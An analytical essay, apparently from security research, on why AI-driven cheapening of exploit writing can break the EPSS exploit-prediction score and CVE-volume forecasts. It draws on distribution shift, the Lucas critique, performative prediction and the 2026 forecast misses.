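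Knowing the new base rate is not enough to determine how to correct the scores because, as Tasche notes, many different adjustments produce the required average. An analyst could, for instance, triple every score when the base rate triples. A score of 10% would then become 30% instead of 25%, and a score of 40% would become an impossible 120% unless capped. To choose between the methods, the analyst has to decide what stayed fixed through the change, which may be the hardest thing to know after a capability jump.

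### The relation itself changes

Finally, suppose attackers with AI tools begin to write their own exploits for flaws that have no public code. They still use 20% of the first group, but now use 5% of the second group instead of 0.5%. P(y | x) has changed, while P(x) has not.

| | Flaws | Score | Attacked before | Attacked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
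| No public code | 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 45 |
| All flaws | 1,000 | | 24.5 | 65 |
| Share of attacked flaws that a list of the first 100 covers | | | 82% | 31% |

The team's list now covers 20 of the 65 attacked flaws, or 31%, although every score on it is still correct. Anyone who checks the 100 flaws on the list will find that attackers used 20 of them, as the scores predicted, so the list's efficiency is still 20%. But the number of attacked flaws that the team leaves unfixed has risen from 4.5 to 45.

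This failure is dangerous because the error is entirely among the low scores, which people use as a reason to stop looking. A rise in the base rate is easier to catch because it leaves the high scores visibly too low, so a user who checks them will find the problem. Even a calibration plot that includes the low scores may not alarm anyone. If both axes run from 0 to 100%, the point for the second group moves up by only 4.5 percentage points, in the corner, though it represents 900 flaws and a tenfold rise in attacks.

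Monitoring the inputs does not help either, because they have not changed. Without outcome data, a monitor can detect only changes in P(x), the distribution of inputs, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues would still estimate the base rate at the old 2.45%. A complete count of attacks would reveal the failure, since the scores predicted about 25 and there were 65, but someone would have to look for attacks on all 1,000 flaws.

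Applying the base-rate formula would do harm. An analyst who learned that the base rate had risen from 2.45% to 6.5%, and assumed that attackers were choosing flaws as before, would multiply all the odds by 2.77. The correct score of 20% would become 41%, and the score of 0.5% would become 1.4%, still far below the true 5%. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same weakness in a simulation study of 2,592 scenarios, each run 200 times. Resetting only a model's starting value, which multiplies all the odds by one number, did poorly when the relation between inputs and outcome had changed.

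Retraining on outcomes from the new period would correct the scores to 20% and 5%, but it would not restore the lost coverage. The 100 flaws with public exploit code are still the most likely targets, so the retrained model would rank them first, and fixing them would still cover 31%. To get back to 82%, the team would have to fix about 760 flaws. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. At that rate, a company could fix those 100 flaws and 55 others, which would cover 35%. The score's ranking power has dropped from 0.87 to 0.61 because public exploit code has become a weaker clue, and refitting cannot change that. The model needs a new input that shows which of the other 900 flaws are likely targets.

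*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequent changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes in tabular data, the kind that EPSS uses, to missing variables and hidden confounders. In the example, the missing input could be whether somebody has a private exploit. Suppose that attackers use 20% of the flaws for which anybody has a public or private exploit, and no others. If attackers used to have private exploits for 2.5% of the second group, they would have used 0.5% of it. If AI raises that share to 25%, they use 5%. For a model with data on private exploits, only the mix of cases would change, and its scores would remain correct. Nobody outside the attackers' circle has that data, but a test of how easily an AI system can write an exploit for a given flaw might partly replace it.

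Some changes in the relation do less damage. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines patients in Silesian intensive care units from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet a model tested on later patients still ranked them well by risk and mainly needed a new baseline, because the changes partly cancelled out. EPSS may not hold up as well, because attackers, unlike diseases, gain by doing what a model does not predict. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that adversaries can cause any kind of shift. At the time, they considered cases where P(x) and P(y | x) change together "impossible to solve".

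### The recording of outcomes changes

All of this assumed that an attack gets into the data. EPSS in fact learns the probability of a recorded attack. Leaving false alarms aside,

P(recorded attack | x) = P(attack | x) × P(recorded | attack, x).

The number of CVEs found under attack each month can rise because attackers are exploiting more of them or because detection has broadened. When Empirical Security released version 4, its sensors were finding attacks on about 12,000 CVEs a month, up from almost 8,000 in December 2022. Attackers may have become busier, but the developers had also started to count malware and detections on individual machines. Anyone using the monthly number to measure danger would have to separate the two effects, for instance by counting only the attacks that the older sensors found.

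Changes in the opposite direction are worse because they can hide the error. Suppose attackers in the example use 45 flaws from the second group, but AI-written exploits look so different from known ones that sensors recognise attacks on only one in ten of these flaws. Sensors would then record 4.5 attacked flaws, the same number the old scores predicted. The model would appear well calibrated, and retraining would reproduce the error.

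Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. It arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in diagnostic medicine to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. More generally, an earlier decision can determine which outcomes are observed. Security teams make such decisions whenever they write signatures for the flaws they expect attackers to use, or search for intruders on the machines with the highest scores. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) warns that a model fitted to the checked cases can look well calibrated on them while it over- or underestimates the risk for everyone else. Its simulations suggest that when selection depends on chance and known properties of the cases, analysts can correct for this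 by weighting the checked cases to represent the rest. For a security team, that would mean investigating some machines at random, including ones with only low-scored flaws.

A model can even learn how a harm gets recorded instead of learning about the harm itself. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a ranking power of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with other patients who matched them on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model, the figure fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned a lot about which patients get scanned where. Likewise, whatever EPSS has learned about which flaws get a signature would lose its value if defenders began writing signatures for different flaws.

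### Attacks outpace the score

Even a correct relation is of no use if the score arrives too late. If an attacker turns a patch into an exploit by the evening, the first daily EPSS score to reflect reports of the attack will appear the next morning at the earliest, so the user sees a low score until after the attack. More frequent updates would help only to the extent that the inputs change before the attack. If nobody publishes anything beforehand, even an hourly score would rise only afterward.

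The usual test can miss this. The version 3 test covered only CVEs that existed on 1 December 2022, so it excluded a flaw that appeared on 5 December and was attacked the next day. As more attacks come in the first days after publication, the test misses more of them and becomes a worse measure of how well the predictor handles the flaws that need the fastest decisions.

Outcomes also arrive late, which slows retraining. Suppose the relation in the example breaks suddenly, and three months later an analyst refits the score on the latest 12 months of cases with complete outcomes. Since each outcome takes 30 days to observe, ten of those months fall before the break and two after. For flaws without public code, the refitted score will be (10 × 0.5% + 2 × 5%) / 12, or 1.25%, when the true figure is 5%. Using only the last two months would give the right answer on average, but with a sixth of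 the data, which is a serious loss when attacks are rare.

A delay in learning outcomes makes an evaluation out of date but does not by itself bias it. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), bias arises when the outcomes that analysts can see depend on the model's decisions or on the outcomes themselves. Attack data are biased in this way because attacks that nobody has noticed yet count as "no attack". The latest months will therefore tend to look safer than they were, just when the analyst most needs accurate data on them.

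### Harm moves to cases without a score

EPSS can score every CVE correctly and still miss a growing share of the damage if attackers turn to flaws that have no CVE. Users see nothing unusual, since no score is wrong. Suppose attackers use 35 flaws that are not in the catalogue, in addition to the 65 in the example. The list of 100 then covers 20 of the 100 attacked flaws, or 20%, but coverage calculated from the catalogue is still 20 of 65, or 31%.

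Recalibration and retraining cannot fix this, because both work on cases that are in the data. The developers of EPSS knowingly accepted part of this limitation. Anyone could enter an undisclosed flaw into the version 1 spreadsheet, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that moving to a more complex, centrally run model in version 2 meant giving up this ability. The trade was a good one at the time, because it produced much better scores for the flaws most companies had to deal with.

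AI could increase the harm from flaws that a predictor misses because they have no score, and not only by finding zero-days. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a future of "ephemeral software", small applications that AI systems write on demand and people may use only briefly. Many of their flaws would never enter a registry such as CVE. The post doesn't estimate how much harm these flaws would cause, and a flaw in a program with one user may attract few attackers. To find out, researchers would have to start from intrusions, recording how each intruder got in and counting how often the flaw had a score.

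## What is the Lucas critique, and does it apply to attackers?

A score that relies on public exploit code becomes unreliable once attackers can have AI write exploits for them. Economists had a similar problem in the 1970s with equations that linked inflation to unemployment. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such equations failed because they summarise people's choices, and people choose differently when their circumstances change. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

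The argument depends on the difference between reduced-form relations and structural parameters. A reduced-form relation is a statistical link between observed quantities that does not model the choices that produce it, such as "flaws with public exploit code attract more attacks". A structural parameter is a quantity that determines the behaviour, such as an attacker's costs or gains.

Government advisers at the time used models of the form

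y(next period) = F(y, x, θ, ε),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of coefficients estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an adviser fed different values of x into the model and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ describes how households and firms decide, and that their best decision depends on the policy they expect. If λ stands for the rule the government follows, the coefficients are really θ(λ). A new rule brings new coefficients, so a model fitted under the old rule cannot show what the new one will do, however well it fits the past.

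The resulting error can be large. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit for investment affects firms' equipment purchases, implicitly assuming that firms expect every change in the credit to be permanent. Lucas considered an economy in which firms know that the credit comes often but never lasts. He calculated that each time the credit returned, firms' demand for equipment could rise about seven times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implied, because firms would hurry to buy before it ended. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the rise was about 4.5 times as large.

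### The inflation example

In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The main forecasting models therefore implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas built a small model of inflation and output, which usually rises when unemployment falls. In the data his model produces, output tends to be high when inflation is high, but a government cannot keep output high permanently by accepting more inflation.

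Each seller in the model sees the price in his own market, p_i, but not the general price level, p. (Prices and output are in logarithms, so small differences are roughly percentages.) A high p_i may mean that demand for his product has grown, which is a reason to produce more. It may also mean that all prices have risen, which is not. Before seeing p_i, sellers expect a general level of p̄. Afterwards, their best estimate of the general level is

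(1 − w) p_i + w p̄, with w = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. When most price surprises affect single products, w is close to 1, and sellers treat a high price mainly as good news about their own product.

A seller raises output above its normal level in proportion to how far his price seems to exceed the general level. With β as the factor of proportion, the increase is β times the difference between p_i and the estimate, which works out at βw(p_i − p̄). Averaged over many markets, the differences between products cancel, so total output y differs from its normal level y* by

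y − y* = βw (p − p̄).

If prices rise by π per year on average and sellers know it, p̄ is last year's price level plus π. Then

y − y* = βw (inflation − π).

Suppose that β = 1, w = 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2%. An economist who plots the data will find that output is (0.5 × inflation − 1)% above normal. In a year with 6% inflation, output is 2% above normal. The economist might conclude that permanent inflation of 6% would raise output permanently. But once sellers expect 6%, π is 6 and output returns to normal. The intercept of the fitted line has moved from −1 to −3. If the new policy also makes inflation so erratic that σ² is three times τ², w falls to 0.25 and the slope halves.

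Lucas found most of the idea in earlier work by Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating his criticisms. Trygve Haavelmo made a similar point in 1944, when he compared a fitted relation to a table of a car's top speed at each throttle position, measured on a flat, dry road. The table may be very accurate, but it becomes useless as soon as something in the engine changes. Marschak argued in 1953 that a forecaster can do without structural parameters while the structure stays the same, but needs them to predict the effect of changing it. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that whether a relation counts as structural depends on which changes one has in mind.

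### Does the critique cover a 30-day forecast?

EPSS forecasts attacks over the next 30 days, and Lucas thought his argument was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. Economic forecasters in his day had good results because they let their coefficients change. They ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and lowered an equation's intercept when its recent predictions had been too high. Lucas described these habits with a model in which the parameters, θ, take a small random step each period. Such drift does little harm to next quarter's forecast, but the steps add up until a long-term forecast is worthless. EPSS's developers also allow for drift by training on a single recent year.

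This defence works only if the coefficients move slowly. Lucas gave the counterexample of a temporary income tax surcharge. People expect it to end, so they immediately change the share of their income that they spend, and even short-term forecasts go wrong. A capability jump could change attackers' behaviour just as suddenly.

People use exploit predictions for more than forecasting. In their 2019 paper on version 1, Jacobs and colleagues listed as an advantage that the model makes counterfactuals easy to create and interpret. Anyone can change an input and read off a new probability. But suppose a code-sharing platform wants to know how many attacks it would prevent by removing exploit code. Removal is a policy change, so the platform can estimate its effect from the points a fitted model assigns to exploit code only if attackers who lose the code would behave as attackers without exploit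 code did in the past.

### An attacker's costs and gains

A simple model shows how those points depend on attackers' circumstances. Suppose that an attacker uses a flaw whenever the gain exceeds the cost, and that gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in some unit of money. If an attack costs c, attackers use a share 1 − c/100 of the flaws. Suppose an attack costs 40 when exploit code is public and 90 when the attacker has to write the exploit, so writing it costs 50. AI then cuts the cost of writing an exploit to 10 and all other costs to 35. (These numbers are invented. Real attackers' costs are mostly unknown.)

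| | Cost before | Attack rate before | Cost after | Attack rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 40 | 60% | 35 | 65% |
| No public code | 90 | 10% | 45 | 55% |
| Difference | 50 | 50 points | 10 | 10 points |

The gains and the attackers' way of choosing haven't changed, but the effect of public code has dropped from 50 percentage points to 10. In a logistic regression like version 1 of EPSS, the points for exploit code would fall from 2.60 to 0.42. If the platform removed the code, it would now prevent 10 attacks per 100 flaws, down from 50. The model can also explain why the attack rate in the previous section's 1,000-flaw example rose only for flaws without public code. Public code saves an attacker the work of writing an exploit, so it loses most of its value when writing one becomes easy.

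Applying the critique to a jump in AI capabilities extends Lucas's argument, which was about changes in policy. He set technology apart in a footnote, suggesting that small random steps probably describe its effects on production well. That description doesn't fit a capability jump, which is large and sudden. His reasoning still applies, though, because an attacker's best choice depends on costs as much as on what defenders do.

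The critique applies in its original form when defenders change their own policy. Suppose they respond to AI by patching so fast that each flaw is worth half as much to an attacker, which means gains range only from 0 to 50. At the new, lower costs, attackers use 30% of flaws with public code and 10% of the others. The rate for flaws without code is back where it started, even though attacking them costs half as much as before.

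If analysts knew the costs and the distribution of gains, they could calculate the new attack rates before any attack happened. In practice they would have to infer the gains from past attacks, which provide much less information than the table suggests. The old rates show only that 60% of flaws are worth more than 40 to an attacker and 10% are worth more than 90. Gains may not be evenly spread, so the share worth more than 45 could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the share worth more than 35 anywhere from 60% to 100%. The new effect of public code could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90 points. The figures of 55% and 65% come from assuming that gains are evenly spread, which nobody has checked.

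The calculation also assumes that flaws with and without public code are otherwise equally attractive to attackers. Researchers may prefer to write exploits for widely used products, which attackers also prefer to target. In that case, part of the original 50-point difference is due to how widely used the products are, and would remain even if public code saved attackers no work.

### Attackers who respond to the score

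Cheaper exploits would undermine an old score even if no attacker knew about it. A score can also change behaviour because people act on it. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, such as a prediction that viewers will like a video, which leads a website to display it prominently. Others are self-negating, such as a report that a road is clear, which may lead drivers to fill it. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon partly answered Morgenstern. They proved that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, there is at least one forecast that will still come true once published.

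Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the measure of error is well behaved. If any of their assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. A stable model also need not be the best one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it.

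Simple arithmetic shows what this means for a risk score. In Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, each retraining turns the current score into

next score = s + b × current score,

where s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the score and b is the strength of the reaction. Suppose attackers would use 40% of some group of flaws if no score existed, but use 5 percentage points fewer for every 10 points of score, because defenders patch high-scored flaws first. Then s is 40 and b is −0.5. A first score of 40% leads to an attack rate of 20%. Retraining gives a score of 20%, which leads to a rate of 30%, and so on through 25% and 27.5%, until the score settles at 40 / 1.5, or about 26.7%. If the reaction is one for one and s is 50, the score jumps from 50% to 0% and back forever, although a score of 25% would have come true.

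Hardt shows that penalising large scores during training can stop such swings, but it can also leave the scores miscalibrated. In the second example, a penalty with the same weight as the squared error makes the score settle at 16.7%, while attackers use 33.3% of the flaws. An analyst who knows b can correct for this, and three successive scores are enough to estimate b. In the first example the scores are 40, 20 and 30, so the changes are −20 and +10, and the ratio of the second change to the first gives an estimate for b of −0.5.

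That estimate requires everything except the score to stay the same. Suppose AI raises s from 40 to 60 before the second retraining. The third score is then 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 50, the changes are −20 and +30, and the ratio is −1.5. The analyst would conclude that people react three times as strongly as they do and that retraining can never settle, when in fact it would settle at 40%. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the environment changes between retrainings, unless one knows something about how it changes. The original framework covers only reactions to the model and excludes capability jumps, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data.

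The framework also leaves out attackers' motives. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes, it assumes that people's responses change smoothly with the model and does not work out what they gain by responding. The strength of the reaction is therefore a reduced-form quantity, so the Lucas critique applies to it. If AI made it easy to switch from one flaw to another, attackers might react to the same score much more strongly than before.

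Goodhart's law is a related idea. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a company rewards its security team for reducing the number of open flaws with an EPSS score above 10%. The team may start with the flaws that are easiest to fix, including those on machines that no attacker could reach, so the number will fall faster than the danger. Attackers could also manipulate the score, for instance by posting worthless code on GitHub to push unimportant flaws up the list. Jacobs and colleagues discussed such manipulation in their 2023 paper on EPSS version 3. They had no evidence of it in practice and thought that using many separate sources would limit its effect.

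Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, suggested in 2019, before the first scores appeared, that attackers might turn to flaws that defenders rank low. In 2023 they wrote that they knew of no evidence, even suggestive, that this was happening, and none seems to have come out since. One plausible reason is that attackers have not needed to switch, because if the typical company fixes only about 15% of its open flaws in a month, many machines with high-scored flaws remain open to attack. Another is that EPSS predicts attempts, including failed ones, so patching affects the data only if attackers notice it and go elsewhere.

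However, it would be hard to recognise this behaviour from attack rates alone. If attackers deliberately chose low-scored flaws, more of those flaws would come under attack, and the same would happen if AI made them cheaper to exploit. A change of version could help to separate the explanations. When version 5 replaced version 4 in June 2026, many scores changed overnight while the flaws themselves stayed the same. If attackers follow the scores, attacks should have moved towards flaws whose scores fell and away from similar flaws whose scores rose. If they respond only to costs, the change of version should have made no difference. (An analyst would still have to allow for defenders, who may have changed their patching order on the same day.)

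### How large is the effect in practice?

Economists mostly accept Lucas's logic, but they have disagreed for decades about how much it matters. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, reports that Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s treated the critique as a practical question and rejected it as a general principle. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also presented British money demand as a case where the critique fails.

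Their method was a test of super exogeneity, a concept that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced in *Exogeneity* (1983). The test compares an equation for how a policy variable, such as the interest rate, has behaved with an equation for how an outcome depends on that variable. If the policy equation changed at some date, the Lucas critique implies that the outcome equation should have changed too, because people would have adapted to the new policy. If the outcome equation stayed the same, the effect that the critique predicts was not visible in that case. An analogous test for EPSS would look for a date when defenders began patching much faster, and check whether flaws with the same inputs were still attacked as often.

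A test may also fail to find a break because the test is weak. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used an artificial economy in which the critique matters a great deal, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in samples of realistic size. If this is typical, the many negative results that Ericsson and Irons collected are little evidence against the critique.

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch 2002, published in a journal in 2005) defended the view that the effect really is small. The US central bank had changed its behaviour around 1980. By one estimate, it raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Rudebusch simulated an economy of people who look ahead, so that the critique was true by construction, and had the central bank change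 its rule halfway through. He then fitted a standard model that ignores expectations to 30 years of data on either side of the change, and tested whether its coefficients had moved. He repeated this 5,000 times for each of several combinations of economy and rule. When nothing has changed, this test still finds a break 5% of the time. Across the combinations with forward-looking people and a changed rule, it found a break in a median of 6% of samples and a maximum of 16%. The coefficients had also moved little, so the result was not just due to a weak test.

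Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the standard test assumes equally large random errors before and after a policy change. A new policy can alter the size of the errors as well as the coefficients, which makes the test much less likely to detect a break. In their simulations, the standard test detected the break in output and inflation at most 10% of the time, and correcting for unequal errors raised the detection rate about fivefold. With the correction, they also found breaks in US data that the standard test had missed.

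The two simulations differ in how drastic the policy change was. When a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation, this kind of model economy has no single stable path. Rudebusch therefore raised the early figure from 0.81 to 1.1, and the later figure by a similar proportion. Lubik and Surico let the early central bank respond by only 0.4, which made the economy much more volatile before the change than after it. When they tried a milder change, from 1.5 to 2.5, the errors differed less and the correction mattered less. Whether the critique is visible seems to depend on the size and kind of policy change.

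Rudebusch gives two reasons why a fitted relation may look stable when circumstances change: the change was too small, or the coefficients are not very sensitive to it. For attackers, the first reason is hard to rely on after a capability jump in which the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181 between one model and the next. The second could still hold, for instance if attackers already have more targets than they can handle and gain little from new exploits. Data are also less scarce than in macroeconomics, where an economist has four quarterly figures a year, while the sensors behind EPSS record attacks on thousands of flaws a month. But many of those attacks come from the same groups and tools, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks would.

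### Structural parameters can drift too

Lucas's critique led many economists to build models from supposedly deeper quantities, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Critics objected that these can change too. The blog post *the lucas critique and hard money* (2012) complains that economists decide by consensus which parameters count as structural, and give some of them "a free pass" without evidence. Another post, *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), turns the argument against the school of models that Lucas inspired. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) pointed out that economists had done little to test whether models with "deep" parameters survive a change of policy, and developed tests for this. Lucas himself came to a similar position. In a passage that Rudebusch quotes, he and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1981 that whether a model is structural is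 an empirical question.

The objection applies especially to attackers, because AI may change their gains as well as their costs. Suppose AI also helps intruders find and sell valuable data, so that gains run from 0 to 150 instead of 0 to 100. With costs of 45 for flaws without public code and 35 for flaws with it, attackers would use 70% of the first group and 77% of the second. An analyst who had measured the new costs perfectly but kept the old gains would have predicted 55% and 65%. Both predictions are too low, but 55% is much closer than the old score of 10% for flaws without public code. If faster patching had instead halved the original gains, so that they ran from 0 to 50, the old score would have been exactly right for those flaws and the analyst's 55% would have been far too high.

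## Why did the 2026 forecasts of vulnerability numbers miss?

A forecast of how many CVEs will appear in a year is about the simplest reduced-form relation in security. It extrapolates from past counts and leaves out who looks for flaws, what resources the search takes, and who decides which bugs get an entry. FIRST, the association that publishes EPSS, makes such a forecast every year to help security teams plan their work. In June 2026 it raised that year's forecast, and in September the count passed the new figure.

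### The February forecast

On 11 February, FIRST (2026), which had just changed its method, forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The top of its range for 2025 was 50,000, and Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the actual total was 49,972. FIRST put the average error of its yearly predictions for 2025 at 7.48% and considered this a sign of reliability. But Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, said the total should ideally have landed on the median.

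The new model allows for a structural break in 2017–2018, when the pattern of CVE publication changed. FIRST does not explain how the model does this. A forecaster might give the years before the break less weight or fit a separate level to them. Either would keep old data from distorting the estimate of the current pattern, but neither would help predict when that pattern will change.

The new interval is also lopsided, because FIRST thought a rise more likely than a fall. The upper end is 1.98 times the median, which is 1.98 times the lower end. This suggests a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, there was about a one in ten chance under the model that the total would exceed 100,000, and about a one in three chance that it would be lower than in 2025. Yet FIRST announced without qualification that 2026 would be the first year with more than 50,000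 CVEs.

### January to April

In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), Jerry Gamblin of FIRST's forecasting team compared the first four months with FIRST's monthly forecasts.

| Month | Forecast in February | Published | Excess | Excess as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | 4,283 | 945 | 28.3% |
| February | 3,320 | 4,420 | 1,100 | 33.1% |
| March | 3,651 | 5,930 | 2,279 | 62.4% |
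| April | 3,564 | 5,660 | 2,096 | 58.8% |
| Total | 13,873 | 20,293 | 6,420 | 46.3% |

Gamblin also gives an average monthly error of 30.6%. This figure measures the same miss, but with each error taken as a percentage of the number published instead of the number forecast.

The comparison has an odd feature. Gamblin gives FIRST's forecast for the whole year as 43,757, and not as the 59,427 in the press release. The lower figure is the sum of the twelve monthly forecasts. It would have meant a fall of 12% from 2025, in a year when FIRST was publicly predicting a record. The two figures probably come from different models, since Gamblin describes the monthly one as trained on 2024 and 2025, while the yearly one takes account of a break in 2017–2018. (Medians of lopsided distributions don't add up to the median of the total, so a single model could produce some gap, but 36% is a lot.)

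The size of the miss depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. The monthly forecasts put 31.7% of the year's CVEs in the first four months. Applying that share to the yearly median forecast of 59,427 gives 18,841, and the actual count was only about 8% higher. The yearly median was therefore still reasonably accurate through April, even though the monthly forecast had missed badly.

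Press coverage confused the two. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection, which it gives as 59,427. If both figures were correct and the excess had continued, the year would have ended with about 87,000 disclosures.

### The revised forecast

In May, Gamblin fitted a new model to the daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 and got a total of 65,632 for the year. FIRST rounded this to 66,000 in its June update. The new total was 50% above the sum of the monthly forecasts, but only 10% above the February median.

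The method was exponential smoothing. In its simplest form, the forecaster keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it with each new observation:

new level = a × latest count + (1 − a) × old level,

where a is between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future day is then the latest level. More elaborate versions add a trend and a weekly or yearly pattern. The method adapts quickly after a jump, because old observations lose weight with every step, but it has no way to anticipate the next jump.

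Gamblin's new forecasts for May to December average 5,667 vulnerabilities a month, almost exactly the 5,660 published in April. The refitted model extended the latest level to the end of the year. Gamblin wrote that the model "assumes the current publication regime persists", but warned only that the total might be lower if the organisations behind the rise slowed down. The same analysis predicted that AI-assisted auditing would become significant in the second half of 2026, but the forecast made no allowance for it.

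The count soon rose above the revised forecast. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. The revised forecast for August was 5,499. DefectDojo, which sells vulnerability-management software, reports in *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the National Vulnerability Database listed 15,074 new CVEs for September, against a revised forecast of 5,736 and an actual count of 4,537 a year earlier.

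The tallies disagree, so combining figures from different tallies into one series is unsafe. Google's figure for January is 18% above Gamblin's, and its figure for August is 16% below the 12,719 implied by DefectDojo's totals. But by any of these tallies, the revised forecast for August was too low by about half or more.

According to Greig, CISA had counted more than 67,000 CVEs for the year by late September, and experts projected about 96,000 for the full year. This projection also proved too low. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025.

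| Figure for the whole of 2026 | Made in | Total | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of FIRST's monthly forecasts | February | 43,757 | By late July |
| FIRST's median | February | 59,427 | About the end of August |
| Revised forecast | May and June | About 66,000 | Mid-September |
| Projection reported with CISA's count | September | About 96,000 | By mid-November |
| Upper end of FIRST's 90% interval | February | 117,673 | Not by mid-November |

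### More entries or more discoveries?

A CVE count can rise because people find more flaws or because they record more of the flaws they find. Leaving delays aside,

CVEs published = new flaws reported × share that receive an entry + older flaws entered late.

If the excess comes from clearing a backlog, it should shrink again, because a backlog is finite. If flaws have become easier to find, the excess will probably stay and may grow.

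Gamblin attributed the increase to changes in how vulnerabilities were recorded. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Part of that increase came from a campaign to give CVE identifiers to flaws that GitHub had previously listed only in its own database. VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837 over the same period. Gamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1% of all the flaws recorded and concluded that there was no "vulnerability explosion".

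The way organisations catalogue vulnerabilities can change the total by thousands. The CVE Program has allowed more and more organisations to issue identifiers, and Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation, attributes part of the growth in records to this. The Linux kernel team gives identifiers to ordinary bugs because, in its view, any bug might turn out to affect security. That policy made it the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025, according to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026). The busiest day of early 2026 was 25 March, with 619 new CVEs, mostly because three organisations happened to publish large batches that day.

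Still, Gamblin's figures cannot show how much of the excess came from cataloguing. The rises of 3,528 and 811 are measured against early 2025, while the excess of 6,420 is measured against a forecast. That forecast must already have included some output from GitHub and some growth since early 2025, so the fact that the two rises add up to 68% of the excess means little. Attributing the excess properly would require a separate forecast for each organisation.

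GitHub's own account also fits poorly with the idea that it was only clearing old entries. According to Cyber Daily (2026), GitHub said that vulnerability reports on its platform quadrupled between the last 90 days of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The number of people reporting more than doubled, and no one person accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. Staff copying old advisories into the CVE catalogue would not bring in thousands of new reports from outsiders. Both may have happened at once, since a report is not yet a CVE, and GitHub could have been working through old advisories while new reports arrived.

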